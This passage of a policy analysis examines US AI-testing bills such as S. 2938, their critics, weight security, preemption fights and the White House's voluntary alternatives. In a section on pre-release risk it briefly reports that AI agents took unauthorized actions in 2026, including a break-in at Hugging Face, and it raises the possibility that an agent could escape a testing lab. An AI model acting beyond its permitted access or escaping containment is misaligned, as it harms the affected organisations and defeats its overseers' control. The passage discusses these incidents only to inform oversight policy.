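Dean Ball, a former technology adviser in the Trump administration, called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that later attacked Blackburn's draft too.

S. 2938 gives no official the power to refuse a release, so the charge is wrong if taken literally. But the bill also sets no deadline for tests, so an official who disliked a model could block its release by leaving the required evaluation unfinished. The official would not have to give a reason, and the developer would have no decision to appeal.

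The 2024 bill, S. 5616, contained an open veto but gave developers more protection, including a 90-day limit on reviews. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" and compared the evaluations to CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. That phrase is not in the bill, but a developer could deploy its model unless the Under Secretary found a serious risk and prohibited it.

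The sponsors of S. 2938 described their program as a source of information. Senator Hawley said, according to his office, that testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks." He is right that the bill is mainly about information if participating in the program only means cooperating, but Ball is largely right if it means waiting for the tests to end. A developer could ask a court to order the department to finish, but the model might no longer be competitive by the time the lawsuit ended. Congress could resolve most of this disagreement by letting a cooperative developer release its model after a set deadline, even if the tests are incomplete.

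### Evidence for Congress or regulation?

Coyle called the combination of disclosure duties and fines a de facto regulatory scheme and predicted that it was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort." The sponsors, by contrast, said in the purposes section of S. 2938 that the program would ensure that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing." MacKenzie likewise wrote in ARI's announcement that the bill would generate empirical data to inform future regulation.

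There is good reason to make testing compulsory even if the only aim is to collect evidence, because the developers of the most worrying models would have the most reason to avoid voluntary tests, and the results could make the industry look safer than it is. The government already compels companies to provide information without licensing them. For example, businesses that receive the Census Bureau's economic census must answer it or risk a fine.

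But a business can keep selling its products while it fills in a census form, whereas S. 2938 would forbid a developer from releasing its model until it complied. The daily fine already punishes developers that refuse to take part, so the department doesn't need the ban to collect data. The ban mainly helps the department examine a model before the public can use it. That is a reasonable safety measure, but it goes beyond gathering evidence for Congress.

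The bill's instructions for the permanent plan also support Coyle's argument. The Secretary of Energy "shall" recommend licensing requirements and other forms of oversight. If the tests found little danger, the Secretary could recommend very light requirements, but the text doesn't clearly allow recommending none, so the program would be based on the assumption that some regulation should follow. Coyle's "certain" is still too strong, because Congress would have to enact any licensing system and could ignore the recommendations.

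### Compliance costs and the American lead

Reason argued that Hawley's two bills, S. 2938 and the AI LEAD Act, would make companies spend more time and resources "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of maintaining American dominance in AI. When Hawley introduced S. 2938, Axios reported that the White House was giving a similar warning about regulation in general.

Reason did not estimate the cost. Developers already have most of the materials the department could request, so preparing them would probably cost a large company little compared with training the model. Delay could matter much more. If the best American model were six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and testing postponed its release by 90 days, the American lead in models available to customers would shrink by about half. But the developer could continue its research during the delay by using the model internally and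 training its successor.

A better argument is that the bill might burden American companies more than foreign ones. S. 2938 covers a foreign developer that offers a large enough model in the United States, but the government could have trouble collecting the fine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) describes a similar problem with lawsuits. Delivering legal papers to a Chinese company with no American office requires a slow international procedure. The Foundation praised a provision in Blackburn's draft that would make foreign developers appoint an agent in the United States to accept them. S. 2938 has no such requirement, so a Chinese developer might ignore the Energy Department while its American competitors waited for test results.

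#### How supporters used the same argument

Supporters rarely accepted that safety rules and American leadership conflict. Romney's group named its bill, S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The opening section says the government should address extreme risks while ensuring that the domestic industry can "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries." It adds that new requirements should not shut out new companies. The bill's findings focus on the risk that AI will help terrorists or hostile states develop weapons.

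In the sponsors' announcement, Romney said the bill would preserve "America's competitive edge," and Moran said the senators had written it after hearing from the technology industry. The bill's cybersecurity standards are the clearest example of a safety rule that could protect that edge. A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of an expensive training run for almost nothing. Stronger security would reduce this risk and make it harder for terrorists to obtain the model.

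S. 2938 also mentions competitiveness, but as something that AI itself puts at risk, along with national security and civil liberties. The bill does not explain how testing would help. In a statement that Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published in support of her draft, ARI's Brad Carson argued that rules can help America lead by building public trust in AI. This is plausible for rules that let people see whether a product is safe, but less convincing for the Energy Department program, because much of its testing would be classified and the department would not have to publish its results.

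### A second testing program

The Foundation for American Innovation agrees with Blackburn that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models. It supports the part of her draft that would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law, but objects to a separate program at the Energy Department, which would have to start within 90 days with no new money. It argues that CAISI already works with developers and the national laboratories.

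The draft published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office does create a lot of overlap. Besides the compulsory program, it would have the Commerce and Energy Departments set up a joint program for voluntary tests, which could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. With CAISI, that would make three federal efforts to evaluate AI systems. Congress could at least require them to share tests and staff.

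But CAISI could not replace the compulsory program under this draft, because it would rely on public or volunteered information and get no new enforcement powers. A developer could withhold a model by declining to cooperate. Congress could give CAISI the power to require tests instead of creating another program. Romney's group also chose the Commerce Department for its review office. The objection about duplication is therefore more about which agency should do the testing than about whether testing should be compulsory.

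The Foundation also opposes mandatory testing. It says the creation of CAISI settled that debate in favor of voluntary standards, and that the government should not become an "FDA for AI models." The comparison exaggerates what the draft would do, since the FDA can refuse to approve a drug but the Energy Department could not reject a model. Congress also remains free to choose another system, because a reorganization by the Commerce Secretary does not bind lawmakers. The Foundation may still be right that voluntary testing works well when companies want to take part, since engineers might speak more openly to evaluators who cannot fine their employer.

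### The nationalization study

The Foundation also criticized Blackburn's draft for directing the Energy Department to "study the nationalization of AI labs." The draft requires something close to this, but only if superintelligence "seems likely to arise."

Reason's later article *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* went much further and said S. 2938 would allow the department to nationalize the technology if it considered dangerous events probable enough. The bill gives the department no such power. Reason argued from this reading that fewer people would try to advance AI if the government could take over any company whose product was too good.

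The argument about incentives does not depend entirely on that mistake. A government plan to take over AI companies might make investors nervous even if Congress never voted on it. The constitutional requirement to pay just compensation would limit their losses, though they could disagree with the government about what a company was worth. Developers might also be less open with a department that was collecting their code and considering how to take control of them.

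Hawley and Blumenthal saw it as an advantage that their bill prepares for extreme scenarios, according to Biometric Update. If a company were about to build a system that could escape human control, Congress would have little time to work out its options. That is a good reason to plan ahead, but the bill could call for a range of emergency measures without naming nationalization. Removing the word would not reduce the department's power, and it would give opponents less to criticize.

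### Keeping many companies' weights in one place

S. 2938 and Blackburn's draft would both let the Energy Department demand model weights, which the Foundation calls among the most sensitive commercial assets in any industry. Every extra copy gives thieves another place to attack, and the department has a poor record of keeping intruders out. The Foundation lists several breaches:

- 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014, or about three a month
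- the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence got into business networks of the department and its nuclear security agency
- a July 2025 breach of a Kansas City site that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons

The department also has long experience with classified work. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a separate Senate proposal from Senator Joe Manchin's office, notes that the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and that its nuclear security agency runs classified computers to help maintain the nuclear stockpile. Biometric Update likewise cites the department's expertise in supercomputing and national security research as a reason to put the program there.

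The Department of Energy had probably been storing a frontier model's weights for at least a month when Hawley introduced S. 2938. In August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that Venado, a supercomputer at the department's Los Alamos National Laboratory, was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Running a model on a computer normally requires a copy of its weights there. Researchers from three laboratories would share the system under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

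This weakens the claim that the department cannot be trusted with weights at all. The SolarWinds example concerns business networks, and the Foundation does not show that intruders reached classified systems in any of its examples. But OpenAI chose to work with Los Alamos and could negotiate the terms. A compulsory program might collect weights from every major developer, so one successful attack could expose much more. S. 2938 calls for classified testing but does not require the department to keep the weights on a classified network.

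Blackburn's draft also protects confidential material inconsistently. If a company voluntarily gave such material to CAISI, the draft would exempt the material from public-records requests and allow only the company and the center to see it. The compulsory Energy Department program has no such clause, so companies required to hand over their secrets would get less protection than those that volunteered them. Extending the clause to the compulsory program would fix this.

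It would not stop hackers, but Congress could reduce the risk of theft by requiring evaluators to use the developer's own secure computers whenever possible and to delete any copies after testing. The Foundation also cites the White House's advice against government coercion of AI providers, but the passage it quotes concerns partisan control of content, not access to weights.

### Open models

S. 2938 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, which would create difficulties for people who modify open models. If a researcher downloaded a covered model, modified it substantially and published the new version, the department could ask for the original training data, which the first developer may never have released. The bill has no exception for information a person doesn't have. A court might excuse the researcher, but few people would publish a model if they had to rely on that to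 avoid the daily fine.

However, developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, so the case for testing before release is stronger for an open model than for one that a company can switch off. Theft of a government copy is also less of a concern, since it would matter only until the developer published the weights as planned.

Congress could limit the duties to the developer that did the original large training run. This would protect most researchers but also exempt people who removed a model's safeguards and published the result. A narrower exception, excusing people only from providing information they don't have and cannot reasonably get, would keep those modified models subject to testing.

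### Before training and during internal use

The MIRI researcher regretted that disclosure was not required before training and internal use. Without it, the researcher argued, the government cannot know with confidence which capabilities companies are creating until the models are released. The researcher considers superintelligence a threat even before its developer starts using it. People who doubt that superintelligence is near could still worry that a company might use its most capable model for months before any outsider examined it.

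The department could probably ask for information earlier, but only if it knew about the project. It must give Congress a proposal for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. This monitoring could reveal large training runs, but Congress would probably have to pass another law to put it in place.

In 2026, AI agents took unauthorized actions, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, while their developers were still testing and training them. These incidents support the researcher's concern that waiting until release can be too late. The ban in S. 2938 would not have applied to them, no matter how severe the damage.

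Disclosure before training, however, might not have prevented the incidents. The government could have learned from a notice that a powerful model was coming, but not about behavior that the developer had failed to anticipate. Rules for isolating agents during tests, monitoring them and quickly reporting failures would address the problem more directly. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who said that testing before deployment "is important, but it is not enough." He wanted lawmakers to add reporting of harmful events, which S. 2938 does not require. The incidents also don't show that superintelligence is close, since an AI system can be good at hacking without matching people at most other tasks.

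The Energy Department's own tests could also pose a risk. Skilled attackers would try to make the most powerful models misbehave, and an AI agent could escape from a government laboratory as well as from a company's. The bill tells the program to develop recommended containment protocols based on its test results, but it sets no containment standard for the tests themselves.

H.R. 9925, a later House bill, gives more attention to the period before release. It covers the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, including risks from internal use. Extending S. 2938 to cover development too could strengthen Ball's objection, because officials who had to examine a model before training could delay its development as well as its release. Requiring developers to notify the government when they begin a large training run, without having to wait for a reply, would avoid most of that risk. The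 department would also learn which developers to question about their safeguards.

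## How far did the bills get in Congress?

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, with a month left in the 119th Congress. No committee appears to have voted on any of them, and S. 2938 had gained one cosponsor in 14 months. Senate leaders tried to negotiate a separate AI safety bill in September, but the talks stalled. Meanwhile, the White House arranged voluntary reviews and audits, which place a much lighter burden on developers than S. 2938 would.

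| Proposal | Introduced | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2081, RISE Act | June 12, 2025 | No committee action known |
| S. 2750, SANDBOX Act | September 10, 2025 | Referred to Senate Commerce |
| S. 2938, Energy Department testing | September 29, 2025 | Referred to Senate Commerce; Blackburn cosponsored in March 2026 |
| H.R. 8094, model transparency | March 26, 2026 | Referred to House Energy and Commerce |
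| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and House Science; Trahan outlined a rewrite in November |
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Draft only | Includes S. 2938's testing program |

S. 2938 was referred to committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and no further action had been recorded as of June 2026 (U.S. Congress). The SANDBOX Act had no recorded committee activity as of that month either (U.S. Congress). H.R. 8094 had no recorded action after its referral as of late August (LegiScan, *US HB8094*, 2026), and neither did H.R. 9925 as of early September (U.S. House of Representatives). News reports from November describe H.R. 9925 as being rewritten and do not mention a committee vote.

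### Cruz's committee and S. 2938

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had introduced the SANDBOX Act 19 days earlier. A chair largely decides which bills a committee considers, so Cruz, who wanted fewer rules for AI companies, could keep a bill that added rules from getting a hearing. Senate leaders can bring a bill to the floor without the committee, which may be why Hawley and Blumenthal sent those leaders their September 2026 request for a vote. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Solender notes, and a bill that skips committee misses the chance to build support through a hearing and a committee vote.

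The committee did advance other AI bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* reports that bills on young people's privacy when they use AI, on chatbots and on AI toys advanced by voice vote. Cruz cowrote the substitute text of the chatbot bill with Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican. The committee therefore had time to consider AI bills and was willing to regulate AI when the subject was children.

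However, Cruz may not be the reason S. 2938 stalled, since his own SANDBOX Act had not moved by June 2026 either. S. 2938 also had little support on the committee, where Blackburn, a Republican, was the only one of 28 members to cosponsor it. When she signed on, Chemical Facility Security News suggested that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

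Hawley held a hearing on AI in September 2026, in a subcommittee that he chairs. The subcommittee, part of the Homeland Security Committee, is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, according to MeriTalk. He used the hearing to promote a new liability bill. This fits the view that he could not get a hearing in the Commerce Committee, but it could also mean that he now cared more about liability than testing.

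Cruz's chairmanship probably made a hearing on S. 2938 less likely, but the evidence is indirect. He is not known to have publicly refused to hold one, and a bill with three supporters in the Senate could easily have stalled under another chair.

In the House, the larger obstacle was the Speaker, Mike Johnson. He signaled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and said Congress should not "smother American innovation." That same week, ten House members, including Obernolte and Trahan, released a letter asking him for immediate action. FedScoop reports that Johnson then canceled a day of votes, which started the recess early. H.R. 9925 was less than two months old at the time.

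Bills that put no duties on developers advanced more easily in House committees. In June, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill directing a federal standards agency to write voluntary guidelines on preparing government data for AI training. It approved the AI Security and Innovation Act by the same margin.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed in September would have gone further than S. 2938 in some respects. The Commerce Secretary could have sent government auditors to test products and asked developers to prove that they were meeting a duty of care by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Negotiators also debated how the government might block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court, according to the Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished.

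S. 2938 does not give anyone the power to block a release. Cruz's negotiations over the new bill show that he was at least willing to discuss mandatory federal testing, even while S. 2938 sat in his committee. The Commerce Department, which his committee oversees, would have run the tests under the new bill, whereas S. 2938 would give the work to the Energy Department. The new bill would also have preempted some state laws, a goal Cruz had pursued with the failed moratorium in 2025.

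The negotiators could not agree on how far to go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called their bill the most likely way for Congress to act that year but expected it to face difficulties. By September 16, Congress had almost no chance left to act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Two weeks later, it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

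Trump's opposition made an agreement less valuable to both parties. He said in mid-September that existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also linked the lack of consensus to his position. A Republican senator who voted for the bill would have risked a dispute with Trump over a measure he might veto anyway.

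### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The Senate talks and the Obernolte-Trahan proposals relied on the same bargain, in which large AI developers would accept federal duties and Congress would override some state AI laws in return. In principle, this could win votes both from members worried about catastrophic risk, who would get national rules, and from members worried about the cost of regulation, who would get one set of rules instead of many.

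The technology industry has a strong interest in federal preemption of state AI laws. CCIA, its trade association, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, but it indicates how much the industry thinks is at stake.

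#### Why supporters of regulation objected

Many supporters of regulation thought they would lose more than they gained by trading state laws for a federal standard. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked Congress not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation). Its members wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

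State legislators had made a similar objection to the three-year freeze in the June discussion draft. In their letter, 203 of them predicted that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state measures in court (Broadband Breakfast). Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," Keith reports. A freeze would be easier to defend if Congress updated federal rules quickly, but it had not passed any of these bills.

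Fiefia's own bill, Utah's HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans. It also would have required incident reports within 15 days and child protection plans for some chatbots, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. If Utah passed HB 286 after H.R. 9925 became law as introduced, the federal ban on new state obligations in transparency, audits and incident reporting would probably invalidate the requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The requirement for child protection plans should survive, because H.R. 9925 lets states protect minors. The whistleblower provision might survive too, since it falls outside the three subjects the ban covers.

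On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a version with "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. It would still override HB 286's 15-day deadline for incident reports, which is more lenient than the 72 hours in H.R. 9925, but Utah could require a more detailed safety plan. It would be harder to compare a state law that was stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as one requiring faster reports about fewer incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is more protective, and the answer would determine how much freedom states kept.

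#### Why conservatives objected

Some conservatives, like Fiefia and the Institute for Family Studies, disliked the bargain because they did not want Congress to override state laws broadly. Others objected to the federal duties. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which is hard to reconcile with mandatory audits backed by fines. A change that wins over the first group, such as making the federal rules a floor that states can exceed, gives the second even less reason to support the bill.

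The administration had also tried to limit state laws without accepting new federal duties. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program's money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

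The pressure may have had some effect even without a court ruling. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original. The letter and the lawsuits may not have been decisive in either state, but a member of Congress who thought they had worked would have less reason to vote for federal audits to get preemption.

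Trahan's rewrite may lose her Republican partner, Obernolte, because it would give developers more federal duties and less protection from state ones. It would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on by the start of December, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

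### The White House's voluntary alternatives

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, the government requests a 30-day examination of new models selected for their cyber capabilities. The order does not use a compute threshold.

Three months later, on September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No compute threshold appears in reports of the accord. It applies to the companies that signed it, whatever the size of their models.

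| | S. 2938 | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | New models selected for their cyber capabilities | Companies that signed |
| Main request or duty | Join government testing; hand over code, data and weights on request | Give the government 30 days to examine a model | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
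| Legal condition of release | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None | None |

A developer that refused to take part in testing for 30 days would owe at least $30 million under S. 2938 but nothing under the order. The order could still work well as long as companies want good relations with the government. Its 30-day window is also an advantage over S. 2938, since evaluators know how long they have and the developer knows how long it must wait. S. 2938 sets no deadline for finishing a test.

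Because the order selects models by capability, it can also cover an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the order covers only one kind of danger, so a model that was very good at helping someone design a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking might not qualify for review. S. 2938 would cover that model if its training compute exceeded the threshold, and would have the Energy Department test for a much wider range of risks.

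The accord relies more on auditors and directors than on government testers. An outside auditor can find failures that a company would rather overlook, and a board committee can make senior managers respond to them. However, companies that write their own rules can make them easy to follow. The biggest gap is that the accord doesn't cover developers that never sign, which are probably the ones that most need an outside examination.

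These arrangements may also have made legislation seem less urgent. The accord came on the same day as the report that the Senate talks had stalled, so it can't have caused them to stall, but it gave senators who were reluctant to regulate another reason to wait. The Senate coalition had said that the companies' earlier voluntary commitments were a step forward but would fall short without binding standards.

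### The defense bill and the end of the Congress

After the November elections, Congress returned for a "lame-duck" session, the weeks before newly elected members take office. Sponsors often use this period to attach proposals to bills that Congress feels it must pass, especially the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In 2026, most of the AI proposals lawmakers tried to add to it concerned chip exports to China. They circulated language from four bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose latest version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and block remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions.

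None of the six proposals covered here was among those four bills, and there is no known attempt to attach any of them to the defense bill. Chip controls had political advantages because they fit the goal of staying ahead of China, and a November scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had just drawn attention to them. They also mostly restrict sales to foreign customers, so lawmakers could support them without settling the argument about testing American models or preempting state laws.

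On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a federal permitting bill that would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters had complained about those costs, but few had probably heard of the Energy Department program.

All five bills, including the SANDBOX and RISE Acts, will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless they become law first. If the sponsors reintroduce them, earlier cosponsors will have to sign on again. Blackburn's draft has no formal status, so it cannot lapse, and the executive order and the accord do not depend on which Congress is sitting.

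S. 2938 might move through committee more easily if Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduced it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cruz will lose the chairmanship of Senate Commerce, probably to Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat. Colorado Senator John Hickenlooper wants to bring AI issues under one select committee. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense," though he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Some incoming House chairs have also lobbied against a select committee, to protect their control over AI bills.

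Passing a bill would remain difficult. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so even if they all agreed, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators to override him. They would also need up to 31 Republicans in the House, where Democrats won at least 259 seats and two-thirds of a full chamber is 290.
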